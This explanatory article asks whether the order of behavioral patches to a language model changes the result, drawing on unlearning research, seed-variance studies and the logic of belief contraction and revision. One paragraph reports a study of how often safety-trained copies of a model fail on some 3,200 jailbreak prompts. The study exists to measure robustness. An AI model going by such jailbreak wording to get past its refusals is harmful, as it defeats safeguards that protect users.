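# Does the order in which forbidden behaviors are patched out of a language model matter?

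## What is a behavioral patch, and what would it mean for order not to matter?

A behavioral patch is a change that a developer makes to a language model already in use, or to the software around it, to stop one unwanted behavior or remove one piece of knowledge. Developers find faults one at a time, so they apply each new patch to a model that already has the earlier ones. Suppose a developer patches its model in March to stop it giving out private people's home addresses, and again in June to stop it writing phishing emails, which trick people into handing over their passwords. In July, a colleague asks whether the model still withholds addresses, and whether the developer would now have the same model if it had found the phishing fault first. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other, so an experiment can answer one without answering the other.

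The word "patch" comes from software, where companies issue small fixes between major versions. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, applied it to language models because major releases typically come only once or twice a year, and customers meanwhile run models with known safety gaps. Their patch is a short learned prefix, but the word fits any small fix made between major releases.

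### How developers make patches

A language model is, mechanically, a very long list of numbers, the weights, together with a fixed recipe for computing with them. Given some text, the computation yields a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the weights. The developer supplies example texts and a loss, a number that is large when the model gives those examples low probability and small when it gives them high probability. The gradient of the loss records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. One training step moves all the weights a little way against the gradient:

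w_new = w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size. Fine-tuning means taking more such steps, usually on a small set of new examples, after the main training is over.

The simplest way to make the March patch is to fine-tune the model on refusals. The developer collects requests for home addresses, pairs each with a polite refusal, and trains the model on these pairs until it is likely to refuse. This changes how the model responds to such requests, but it isn't designed to erase the addresses from the model.

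Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model behaves as if it had not learned certain data. The examples whose influence the developer wants to remove are called the forget set. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the training step to w + η∇L(w), which raises the loss on the forget set and makes those texts less probable. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and found that simple objectives of this kind often damage general ability, because much of the wording in a forget set is unrelated to the knowledge being removed. Most methods therefore add a second loss term that penalizes the model for getting worse on data it should keep.

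A developer can also edit weights directly. Interpretability researchers have tied particular facts to particular weights, and a developer can change only those weights. Some methods solve for the new values with a formula instead of taking many gradient steps. Qiu and colleagues point out that model editing replaces a fact with a specific alternative (this person now works for B, not A), while unlearning may remove something without replacing it.

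Add-on modules leave the original weights unchanged. An adapter is a small set of new weights that works alongside the old ones inside the network; a common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A learned prefix is even smaller. Arif and colleagues put 50 vectors before the user's text, where the model processes them like extra words, and trained only those vectors. They first trained the prefix to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, then to make it favor those answers over the unpatched model's. The prefix added about 0.003 percent to the parameter count of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Such a patch is easy to distribute but also easy to remove, and Qiu and colleagues warn that switching off an add-on module can bring back the unlearned content.

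Some patches sit outside the model, such as an instruction that the developer places before every conversation or a filter that screens requests and answers. OpenAI, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traced its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a training reward meant for a "Nerdy" personality setting. The company filtered creature words out of the training data and removed the reward, a change that affects the weights of later models. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. That instruction works only through the text that GPT-5.5 receives, and a user can delete it.

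### Preservation and commuting

Preservation means that an earlier patch still works after later ones are applied. Two patches commute if applying them in either order gives the same result, just as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 give the same sum. If P is the March patch, Q is the June patch, and w is the original model, the patches commute when Q(P(w)) = P(Q(w)). Preservation requires only that Q(P(w)), the model the developer actually has, still withholds addresses. It can be checked on that model alone, whereas checking whether the patches commute also requires P(Q(w)), which normally nobody has built.

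A side effect is a change in behavior or knowledge that no patch targeted. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe one from June 2025. OpenAI had updated o4-mini to improve the length of its answers. Its automated monitoring then detected an increase in content flags, and the company withdrew the new version less than a week after deploying it.

The table sets out four ways in which the March and June patches could turn out.

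| March, then June | June, then March | Does the earlier patch survive? | Do the patches commute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults gone | The identical model | Yes | Yes |
| Both faults gone, but the model refuses to give a public library's address | Both faults gone, and the model gives the library's address | Yes, in both orders | Only as far as the two faults go |
| Addresses leak again, phishing gone | The identical model | Not in the order March, June | Yes |
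| Addresses leak again, phishing gone | Phishing back, addresses withheld | No, in either order | No |

Simple arithmetic can produce the third row. Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 1. Addresses stop leaking when the number is 2 or more, and phishing stops when it is 0 or less. The March patch adds 1, and the June patch subtracts 2. Applying March first takes the number from 1 to 2 to 0, while applying June first takes it from 1 to −1 to 0. The patches commute, but the final model leaks addresses in either order.

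If each patch runs until its own fault disappears, the March patch moves the number to 2 wherever it started, and the June patch moves it to 0. The last patch applied therefore sets the final number, as the fourth row shows. A real model has billions of weights, so it has far more room to fix both faults at once, but two patches can commute without doing so.

A developer who tries both orders but checks only for addresses and phishing would miss the second row, because finding both faults gone doesn't show how the model handles libraries.

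### What has to be the same?

Whether two patches commute therefore depends on what one compares. The strictest comparison is between the models' weights. If both orders produce identical weights, and the surrounding prompts and filters also match, the two models behave identically except for randomness in how they pick words. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a case close to this, in a model that handles images as well as text. Fifty adapters, one for each removal request, were trained separately from the same starting model, then merged in the original order, in reverse and in a random order. The results were identical at the reported precision because the merging procedure combines all the adapters at once and doesn't use their order.

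Two models can have different weights and still behave identically. For example, swapping two units within a layer of a network, along with all their connections, rearranges many weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same. A difference in weights is therefore weak evidence that any user would notice a difference.

At the level of the patched behaviors, the developer sends both models the same requests for addresses and phishing emails and compares how often each complies. This test is fairly easy to run and has a clear target. The remaining level is everything else the model does, including how it handles harmless questions and arithmetic, its tone, and faults that nobody has found yet. This level has no natural boundary, so no test set covers all of it, and a finding of "no difference" holds only for the tests that somebody ran.

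Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, built the choice of level into their definitions. They took a fixed set of deletion requests, which one unlearning method handles in sequence, and scored each order π by

J(π) = ‖Φ(w_π) − z_R‖²

Here w_π is the final state of the model under that order, Φ selects what to compare (weights, outputs or internal representations), and z_R is a reference based only on the data that remain. They compared weights for small classifiers on top of a frozen network, and output scores on 2,000 test images for a full image network. Measuring distance from the reference suits their purpose, which is to find the best order, but equal distances do not show that two patches commute. Two orders can leave a model equally far from the reference in different directions, so the resulting models can still differ from each other.

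### How much do repeated runs differ anyway?

Two training runs that apply the March and June patches in the same order may still produce different models. Training involves random choices controlled by a number called the seed, usually including the order of examples within each patch. Even with the same seed, small variations in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic can lead to different models. A difference between March–June and June–March therefore counts as an order effect only if it exceeds the difference between one March–June run and another.

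That baseline can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instruction data, five times for each pairing of model and dataset, changing only the random seed. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through the data, the share could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Scores also varied when they reran the benchmark on an unchanged model. A developer who tried each patch order once and got 0.73 for one and 0.82 for another would therefore have no grounds for attributing the difference to the order.

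Results also vary between seeds in larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, accuracy varied more from seed to seed than under any change of data or recipe the study tried. The study estimated that a sound comparison would need about 11 seeds per arm for its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Yet across three seeds, the language the model reasoned in did not change, and the length of its reasoning hardly did. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that seed variance also differs between tasks. Over five seeds, the variance in accuracy was 18.22 on one language-understanding task and 0.07 on another. An experimenter therefore can't reuse a baseline from a different measurement and has to measure seed variance on whatever the patches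 are supposed to change.

The choice between measuring failures prompt by prompt and measuring an overall rate also matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the same 1-billion-parameter base models the same safety training, using seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. They recorded how often each copy failed to refuse each of some 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get round a refusal. After correction for sampling noise, the per-prompt failure rates of two copies correlated at 0.984 on average, so the copies failed on nearly the same prompts. Their overall failure rates agreed less well, and the seed accounted for a noticeable part of the variation in that rate across all the models. Both findings can hold because a correlation ignores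 a shift that makes one copy fail slightly more often on every prompt. They suggest that comparing two patch orders prompt by prompt could reveal a difference that seed noise would hide in an overall score.

Some of the variation attributed to random seeds comes from the order of samples within a single patch. In *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026) showed that reordering the samples in one forget set changes the balance between what a model forgets and what it retains, even with the same optimization budget. An earlier version of the work, *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning*, found, in image models, that deliberate orderings steer the result toward extremes that random orderings reach only by chance.

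None of this is evidence about swapping whole patches, but an experiment on patch order has to hold the order within each patch fixed or average over it. Wang and colleagues hold it fixed by tying every random choice to its request, so swapping two requests changes only their order. It still takes repeated runs to show whether the resulting difference is large compared with the effect of changing the seed.

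### Why events set the order

Developers discover faults over time, so they cannot choose the order of all the patches at the start or train on all of them together. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and again on March 16 to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". The company first clearly saw the rise in mentions of goblins in November 2025, but connected it with the personality setting only after launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

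With personal data, people outside the company set the timetable. The General Data Protection Regulation, a European privacy law that the United Kingdom keeps in its own version, gives people a right to erasure. Article 17 requires an organization to erase a person's data "without undue delay" when certain grounds apply, and Article 12 gives the organization one month from receiving a request to tell the person what it has done. Complex or numerous requests can justify two further months, according to *How long will it take?* from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The right is not absolute, and how far it applies to a trained model's weights is a separate legal question. Where it does apply, a developer can collect requests for some weeks and handle them together, but cannot wait a year for more to arrive.

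*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) formalizes this situation. Its "deletion requester" chooses which data points to delete and in what order, and can base each choice on how the model has responded so far, so a requester could look for a damaging sequence. *FIT to Forget* (2026) observes that most unlearning research deals with a single forget set and a single removal. However, *ICCU* (2026), a method for requests that keep arriving, lists invariance to their order as a requirement. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, because ten patches already have 3,628,800 possible orders.

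## What does logic say about removing beliefs one after another?

Nobody can test every order of ten patches, but a proof about something simpler than a language model can cover all of them at once. Logicians study an ideal reasoner, usually called the agent, who holds a set of beliefs and has to give some of them up. For this agent, preservation can be proved in two lines, but commuting fails in an example with only two beliefs.

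The standard theory of belief change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) still describes it as the dominant approach. AGM grew partly out of earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes to legal codes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). A legislature repealing a rule has a problem much like that of a developer patching out a behavior. If the rule also follows from two others still in force, the repeal has no effect until the legislature chooses one of those to remove as well.

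### Contraction and its six postulates

AGM represents the agent's beliefs as a belief set, K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. An agent who believes that the bakery is open and that its lights are on therefore also believes that if the lights are on, the bakery is open. No real person keeps track of all the consequences of their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the agent is committed to believing, which may be far more than it has in mind.

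Contraction removes a sentence p from the agent's beliefs K without adding its opposite, and the result is written K ÷ p. Revision, which adds a belief and removes whatever contradicts it, is a separate operation. Deleting p alone is rarely enough, because other beliefs may imply it. If the agent believes both r and "if r then p", it must also give up one of them, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM therefore sets six conditions, the basic postulates, for any reasonable way to contract, rather than prescribing a single one. In the table, Cn(X) is everything that follows from X, so Cn(∅) contains only logical truths such as "it is raining or it isn't". K + p is what the agent believes after adding p to K and drawing all the consequences.

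| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its own consequences | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) |
| Success | p goes, unless it is a logical truth | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p |
| Inclusion | Contraction adds nothing | K ÷ p ⊆ K |
| Vacuity | If the agent didn't believe p, nothing changes | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences get the same treatment | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q |
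| Recovery | Putting p back restores everything lost | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p |

There is an equivalent description that is easier to picture. A possible world is one complete way for things to be, in which every sentence is either true or false. The agent allows some worlds and excludes the rest, and it believes exactly what is true in all the worlds it allows. Fewer beliefs therefore mean more worlds. To stop believing p, the agent has to admit at least one world where p is false, and the natural candidates are those closest to what it believed before:

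[K ÷ p] = [K] ∪ min([¬p], ≤)

Here [K] is the set of worlds the agent allows, [¬p] is the set of worlds where p is false, ≤ ranks worlds by closeness, and min picks the closest. If the agent doesn't already allow a world where p is false, the six basic postulates require only that it add some. Choosing these worlds by a ranking, as in the formula, corresponds to the six postulates plus two more about giving up sentences of the form "p and q".

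### Why a removed belief stays removed

Suppose the agent contracts by p, which isn't a logical truth, and then by q.

1. By Success, K ÷ p does not contain p.
2. By Inclusion, (K ÷ p) ÷ q is a subset of K ÷ p, so it does not contain p either.

The same reasoning covers any number of removals, in any order. Contraction can add possible worlds but never rules any out, so the world added when p was removed, in which p is false, remains after every later removal. The proof uses only two of the six postulates, Success and Inclusion, so a critic of any of the other four can still accept it. But these two must hold at every step, and both have critics.

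One objection to Success is that people seem to have beliefs that nothing would make them give up. Logicians model this with shielded contraction, which leaves such beliefs in place. Preservation then does not apply to those beliefs, because they were never removed. An objection to Inclusion is that people usually abandon a belief because they have learned something that contradicts it, and that new information arguably belongs in the resulting set of beliefs. If a removal step can also add beliefs, line 2 of the proof no longer holds. Inclusion is not guaranteed for neural networks either, since they can regain what earlier training removed.

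Removing a belief gradually is less of a threat. *Decrement Operators in Belief Change* (Sauerwald and Beierle, 2019) studies operations that may have to be applied several times before a belief is removed. In the paper's example, a woman with a new phone takes a while to lose the belief that she must press a sequence of buttons to open her favorite app. One of the paper's postulates prevents any application from adding beliefs, so once a belief is removed, further applications can't bring it back.

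### Two orders, two results

Return to the agent who believes that the bakery is open (p) and that its lights are on (q). It allows only one world, open and lit. It excludes three others, which it ranks as follows, closest first:

1. closed but lit (someone may be cleaning)
2. closed and dark
3. open but dark

Assume that when the agent admits a world, the worlds it still excludes keep their ranking.

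If the agent gives up "open" first, it admits as possible the closest world where the bakery is closed. The lights are on in that world, so the agent still believes that they are on. When it then gives up "lit", it also admits the closest dark world, where the bakery is closed. The agent now considers three worlds possible, and in one of them the lights are on and the bakery is closed, so it no longer believes "if the lights are on, the bakery is open".

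If the agent gives up "lit" first, the closest dark world is again the one where the bakery is closed and dark. Admitting that world also ends the belief that the bakery is open. The agent then has no belief in "open" left to give up, so Vacuity requires it to leave its beliefs unchanged. It still allows two worlds, and in both the bakery is open if the lights are on.

| | "Open" first, then "lit" | "Lit" first, then "open" |
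|---|---|---|
| Worlds allowed after one removal | Open and lit; closed but lit | Open and lit; closed and dark |
| Worlds allowed after both | Open and lit; closed but lit; closed and dark | Open and lit; closed and dark |
| Believes "open"? | No | No |
| Believes "lit"? | No | No |
| Believes "if lit, then open"? | No | Yes |

Preservation holds in both columns, but the removals don't commute. As with the library's address, someone who checked only the two targets would find no difference. But if a passer-by later mentions that the lights are on, only the agent in the right-hand column will conclude that the bakery is open.

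### What the basic postulates leave open

The example relied on the excluded worlds keeping their ranking, which the basic postulates don't require. The postulates restrict what K ÷ p may be, given K, but the next contraction starts from a different belief set. Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2019) point out in *A Conditional Perspective for Iterated Belief Contraction* that the postulates don't specify how the agent should carry its strategy over.

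Suppose that after giving up "open", the agent changes its ranking to put open but dark ahead of closed and dark. Giving up "lit" then admits open but dark. The agent still believes "the bakery is open or the lights are on", but it no longer believes "if the bakery is open, the lights are on" or "if the lights are on, the bakery is open". If it instead ranks the two dark worlds equally, it admits both and has no opinion about the bakery. Each of these steps satisfies all six postulates.

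A belief set also contains too little information to determine what remains after a belief is removed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob's belief about Smith rests on his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical, but if both give up the belief about the party, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favor and Bob no longer has a view on her vote. Theories of repeated change therefore use an epistemic state, which includes both the beliefs and the ranking that determines how they would change next.

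Work on how that ranking should change under contraction began late. In *Extending the Harper Identity to Iterated Belief Change*, Booth and Chandler (2016) still described it as underdeveloped compared with the work on revision. In *On Iterated Contraction*, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2017) then proposed four further postulates and proved them equivalent to conditions on the ranking. Under these conditions, when the agent gives up p, the worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves, and so do the worlds where p is false. If a world where p is false was strictly closer than a world where p is true, it stays strictly closer, and if it was at least as close, it stays at least as close.

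Such rules forbid the reshuffling that the basic postulates allowed, so in the bakery example the two orders must give different results. Closed and dark was strictly closer than open but dark, so it must remain closer after the agent gives up "open". Giving up "lit" can then admit only closed and dark.

With other rankings, the added postulates leave the agent more freedom. Let q now be "the café next door is open", and suppose the closest excluded world is the one where only the bakery is closed, followed by the one where only the café is closed, and then the one where both are closed. An agent that keeps this ranking fixed will admit the two worlds with a single closure whichever belief it gives up first, so its removals commute. It will still believe that at least one shop is open.

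When a second agent gives up a belief, it moves the worlds where that belief is false as far forward in its ranking as Konieczny and Pino Pérez allow. After it gives up "the bakery is open", the world with both shops closed moves ahead of the one with only the café closed. When it then gives up "the café is open", it admits the first of these worlds as possible but still rules out the second, so it ends up believing that if the bakery is open, so is the café. In the reverse order, it ends up believing that if the café is open, so is the bakery. The two agents started with the same beliefs and the same ranking, so these don't determine whether the order of removal matters. That depends on the rule for updating the ranking, and logicians have not agreed on one. *Three Approaches to Iterated Belief Contraction* (Ramachandran, Nayak and Orgun, 2011) characterizes three candidates, called moderate,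 natural and lexicographic contraction.

### When exactly does order matter?

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory gives an exact answer, but it needs numbers where AGM needs only an ordering. Each world has a rank, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it, and the worlds it allows have rank 0. The rank of a sentence, κ(A), is the lowest rank of any world where A is true. The agent believes A when κ(¬A) is above 0. There is also a conditional rank, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves B on the supposition that A is true:

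κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

The agent removes a belief A by subtracting the same amount from the rank of every world where A is false, so that the lowest of those ranks becomes 0.

Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, states that removing A and then B gives different beliefs from removing B and then A if and only if three conditions hold together:

- the agent believes both A and B
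- κ(B | ¬A) = 0 or κ(A | ¬B) = 0
- κ(¬B | ¬A) < κ(¬B | A)

The last condition means that the two beliefs support each other. If the three excluded bakery worlds have ranks 1, 2 and 3, then darkness has rank 2 − 1 = 1 given that the bakery is closed, and rank 3 − 0 = 3 given that it is open. The agent would therefore find darkness much more surprising if the bakery were open than if it were closed.

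Under the middle condition, the closest worlds without one of the beliefs include a world where the other is still true. Closed but lit is such a world, since κ(lit | closed) = 1 − 1 = 0. If closed and dark had been the closest world, giving up either belief would have admitted only that world. Both beliefs would then have ended together, and the order would not have mattered.

The order of two removals therefore doesn't matter whenever the agent treats the beliefs as independent. Independence depends on the agent's own ranking, so beliefs that look unrelated to an outsider may still interact. Spohn also identifies a case where order doesn't matter whatever the ranks. If an agent believes that a parcel is not in London and that it is not in Paris, it can give up those beliefs in either order, because the parcel can't be in both cities.

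Spohn concedes that the failure to commute may seem surprising at first, but argues that an example Sven Ove Hansson published in 1993 shows that we should expect it. The numerical ranks are harder to accept, since few people could say how many units of disbelief they attach to anything. Hild and Spohn (2008) answer that an agent's behavior under repeated contraction determines its ranks, up to a choice of unit. If they are right, order effects carry information about how strongly the agent holds its beliefs and how it connects them.

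### Removing several beliefs at once

If the order of removal causes trouble, the agent could give up both beliefs at once. Logicians call this parallel or package contraction and disagree about what the result should be.

Removing several beliefs at once can't simply be defined as removing them one after another. Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation*, reject that proposal because different orders can give different results and there seems to be no principled reason to prefer one. Suppose an agent believes that Alfred and Barry are both guilty, and considers the other three combinations of guilt and innocence equally plausible. If it gives up Alfred's guilt first, it ends up believing that if Alfred is guilty, so is Barry. If it gives up Barry's guilt first, it ends up believing that if Barry is guilty, so is Alfred. The agent's initial beliefs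 treat the two men alike, so they give no reason to choose either order.

A single contraction by "p or q" also removes both p and q, since each implies "p or q". Fuhrmann and Hansson objected that this can remove too much. In the café example, the agent would also lose its belief that at least one shop is open, which it could have kept.

The proposal that Chandler and Booth favor is to work out what the agent would believe after giving up p alone, and after giving up q alone, and keep only what appears in both:

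K ÷ {p, q} = (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q)

Spohn had derived the same formula from ranking theory in *Multiple contraction revisited* (2010). Order can't matter, because an intersection is the same whichever set comes first. Chandler and Booth prove that the operation satisfies natural extensions of all six basic postulates, and of the two postulates about "p and q", as long as the single contractions satisfy the original postulates. In the bakery example, the operation gives the three-world result, so the agent loses the belief "if the lights are on, the bakery is open".

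Fuhrmann and Hansson reject the formula, which implies that removing more beliefs can never save one that removing fewer would lose. In the bakery example, a sequence of removals can save such a belief. The agent loses the conditional by giving up "open" alone, but keeps it by giving up "lit" and then "open". They tentatively suggest instead that the agent should lose nothing extra by also removing beliefs that would have gone anyway. Since giving up "lit" already ends the belief in "open", removing the two together would then leave the conditional in place.

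Chandler and Booth think this principle is dubious and use the case of Alfred and Barry as a counterexample. Someone who stops believing that Barry is guilty may also stop believing that Alfred is, yet still hold that if Barry is guilty, so is Alfred. It seems reasonable for the same person to drop that conditional too when giving up both beliefs at once. The disagreement is about whether a request to remove a belief still counts when removing another belief would have removed it anyway. In a sequence, Vacuity means that the second request changes nothing, whereas the intersection gives each request its full effect.

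Chandler and Booth side with Spohn on the original objection. Spohn replied that Fuhrmann and Hansson had given no independent reason to think that parallel contraction obeys only the weaker principles they accept. This reply shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that the objection is mistaken.

Parallel contraction removes the order within a batch of requests, but the next batch needs a ranking of possible worlds to start from. Chandler and Booth compute the ranking that each single removal would have produced, then merge these rankings. In the version they single out, the closest worlds from every ranking form the first level of the new one. The procedure then deletes those worlds from all the rankings and repeats until none remain. The order of the batches can still matter, as it can for ordinary contractions, which are batches of one.

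### Putting a removed belief back

A developer may also want to withdraw a patch. The Recovery postulate guarantees that adding p back after a single contraction by p restores the agent's original beliefs. The contraction adds only worlds where p is false to those the agent considers possible, and adding p back rules out all of them.

Restoring one belief after two contractions can also restore the other. Suppose the bakery agent has given up both beliefs and then learns that the bakery is open after all. Whichever belief it gave up first, the only world it still considers possible where the bakery is open also has the lights on, so it believes again that the lights are on. This doesn't contradict the preservation proof, which covers later removals but not later additions. The other belief doesn't always return. In the café example, the agent that keeps its ranking fixed can regain the belief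 that the bakery is open and still have no view about the café.

Removing even one belief is awkward for anyone who wants to erase information, because Recovery can bring the information back. Suppose an agent believes that Ana lives at 14 Mill Lane, York, and contracts by "Ana lives in York". It must also give up the exact address, which implies the city. If the agent later learns that she lives in York, Recovery restores its belief in the full address. Learning any statement that implies the removed belief has the same effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has given up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. When the agent then learns that George is a shoplifter, Recovery requires it to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

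The agent can avoid this by storing its beliefs as a belief base, a list that doesn't automatically include its logical consequences. If the list contains Ana's full address, contracting by "Ana lives in York" deletes the address, and adding the city back restores only the city. Base contraction still satisfies Success and Inclusion, so the preservation proof still applies. The disadvantage is that the outcome depends on how the agent happened to write its beliefs down, as the example of Abe and Bob shows.

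For belief sets, no satisfactory alternative exists. An operation called severe withdrawal avoids Recovery, but it makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. A scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, at least one of the two removals also removes the other belief. The encyclopedia entry, revised in July 2026, still lists finding a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

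## What does logic say about adding corrections one after another?

Many patches teach a model a new behavior as well as removing an old one. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on refusals wants it to decline politely instead of giving out addresses. In the logic of belief change, this is more like revision, which adds a belief and removes others if needed to stay consistent, than contraction, which only removes beliefs. A later revision can undo an earlier correction even when the two are compatible, which can't happen if the agent only removes beliefs.

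### How revision works

AGM builds revision out of two simpler steps. To revise its beliefs K by p, the agent first gives up "not p", then adds p and everything that now follows:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Logicians call this the Levi identity, after Isaac Levi. Revision has six basic postulates of its own. Closure and Extensionality work as they do for contraction, and the other four are:

- Success: the agent believes p afterwards (p ∈ K ∗ p).
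- Consistency: the new beliefs don't contradict one another, unless p contradicts itself.
- Inclusion: the agent gains nothing beyond what follows from K and p together (K ∗ p ⊆ K + p).
- Vacuity: if the agent didn't believe "not p", it simply adds p (if ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p).

In terms of possible worlds, the agent moves to the closest worlds where p is true, so [K ∗ p] = min([p], ≤).

If two corrections are consistent with each other and with everything the agent already believes, the agent keeps both, and their order doesn't matter. When K, p and q are consistent together, Vacuity applies at both steps, so (K ∗ p) ∗ q = (K + p) + q. The reverse order gives (K + q) + p, which is the same set, everything that follows from K, p and q.

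Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, give a more general result that follows from AGM with its two supplementary postulates. If the agent doesn't believe "not q" after learning p, then learning q next gives the same beliefs as learning "p and q" in one step. So two corrections lead to the same beliefs in either order if neither makes the agent reject the other.

This result often doesn't apply to patches. A developer patches a model because it is doing the wrong thing, so the closer analogy is an agent that starts out believing the opposite of both corrections. After accepting one, it may still reject the other. In that case, its beliefs after accepting the second depend on how the first changed its ranking of worlds, which AGM does not constrain.

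### Four postulates for repeated revision

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to protect an agent's conditional beliefs, that is, what the agent would believe if it learned something more. They added four postulates. In the table, Ψ is the agent's epistemic state, and the equations compare beliefs, not rankings.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
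|---|---|---|
| C1 | If the later correction implies the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference | If q implies p, then (Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q = Ψ ∗ q |
| C2 | If the later correction contradicts the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference | If q implies ¬p, then (Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q = Ψ ∗ q |
| C3 | If the agent would believe p after learning q alone, it believes p after learning p and then q | If p ∈ Ψ ∗ q, then p ∈ (Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q |
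| C4 | If the agent would not reject p after learning q alone, it does not reject p after learning p and then q | If ¬p ∉ Ψ ∗ q, then ¬p ∉ (Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q |

Konieczny and Pino Pérez later adapted these postulates to contraction, with much the same conditions on the ranking. The difference is that in a revision by p, the worlds where p is true are the ones that never fall in the ranking relative to worlds where p is false.

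Like the rules for repeated contraction, these postulates need an epistemic state. Suppose two agents believe that the bakery is closed, one because she thinks the baker is ill and the other because he thinks the baker is on holiday. Both then hear that the bakery is open and conclude that the baker is well and at work, so they now have the same beliefs. If they next learn that the bakery is closed, C2 requires each to believe what they would have believed without the first report. She must again believe that the baker is ill, and he must again believe that the baker is on holiday. A rule that used only their shared belief set could not produce both results. Freund and Lehmann first pointed out that C2 contradicts the AGM postulates if revision depends on the belief set alone.

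### The March and June patches under two rules

The four postulates still leave a lot open. Let the agent's beliefs be about which requests to refuse, with p as "refuse requests for home addresses" (the March patch) and q as "refuse requests for phishing emails" (the June patch). There are four worlds, which the agent ranks as follows, most plausible first:

1. refuse neither (¬p, ¬q)
2. refuse addresses only (p, ¬q)
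3. refuse phishing only (¬p, q)
4. refuse both (p, q)

*On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) defines two rules that satisfy all four postulates. Natural revision takes the closest worlds where the correction is true, moves them to the front, and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. Lexicographic revision moves every world where the correction is true ahead of every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group.

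| | March, then June | June, then March |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, after one patch | addresses only; neither; phishing only; both | phishing only; neither; addresses only; both |
| Natural, after both patches | phishing only; addresses only; neither; both | addresses only; phishing only; neither; both |
| Lexicographic, after one patch | addresses only; both; neither; phishing only | phishing only; both; neither; addresses only |
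| Lexicographic, after both patches | both; phishing only; addresses only; neither | both; addresses only; phishing only; neither |

The agent believes whatever is true in the world ranked first. Under natural revision, it refuses only the requests covered by the latest patch, which are phishing requests for the June patch and address requests for the March patch. This happens even though a model could consistently refuse both. If the March patch comes first, the June patch undoes it because the highest-ranked world where the agent refuses phishing is still one where it gives out addresses.

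Under lexicographic revision, the agent refuses both behaviors whichever patch comes first, so its beliefs are the same in either order. However, its ranking of possible worlds depends on the order. Suppose the developer later decides that only one of the two refusals may stay and doesn't specify which. The agent revises by "not both" and moves to the next world in its ranking, which keeps whichever patch came second. A test of the two refusals before this third revision would have shown no order effect.

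Lexicographic revision preserves any number of corrections, as long as they are all consistent together. If one world satisfies every correction and another violates at least one, the last correction that the second world violates makes the first more plausible than the second, and later revisions never reverse that. The worlds that satisfy every correction also keep their original order of plausibility among themselves, so the agent's final beliefs are the same whatever the order of the corrections.

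Learning theory provides further evidence for lexicographic revision. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, reports a result by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets that lexicographic revision can always lead an agent to the truth under suitable assumptions, while the minimal kind of revision in general cannot. The usual objection is that lexicographic revision trusts the latest information too much. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, consider it suitable only for an agent with full confidence in each new piece of evidence. That objection is weaker for patches because they are instructions from someone entitled to give them, although developers do make bad patches.

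### Protecting a correction without giving it priority

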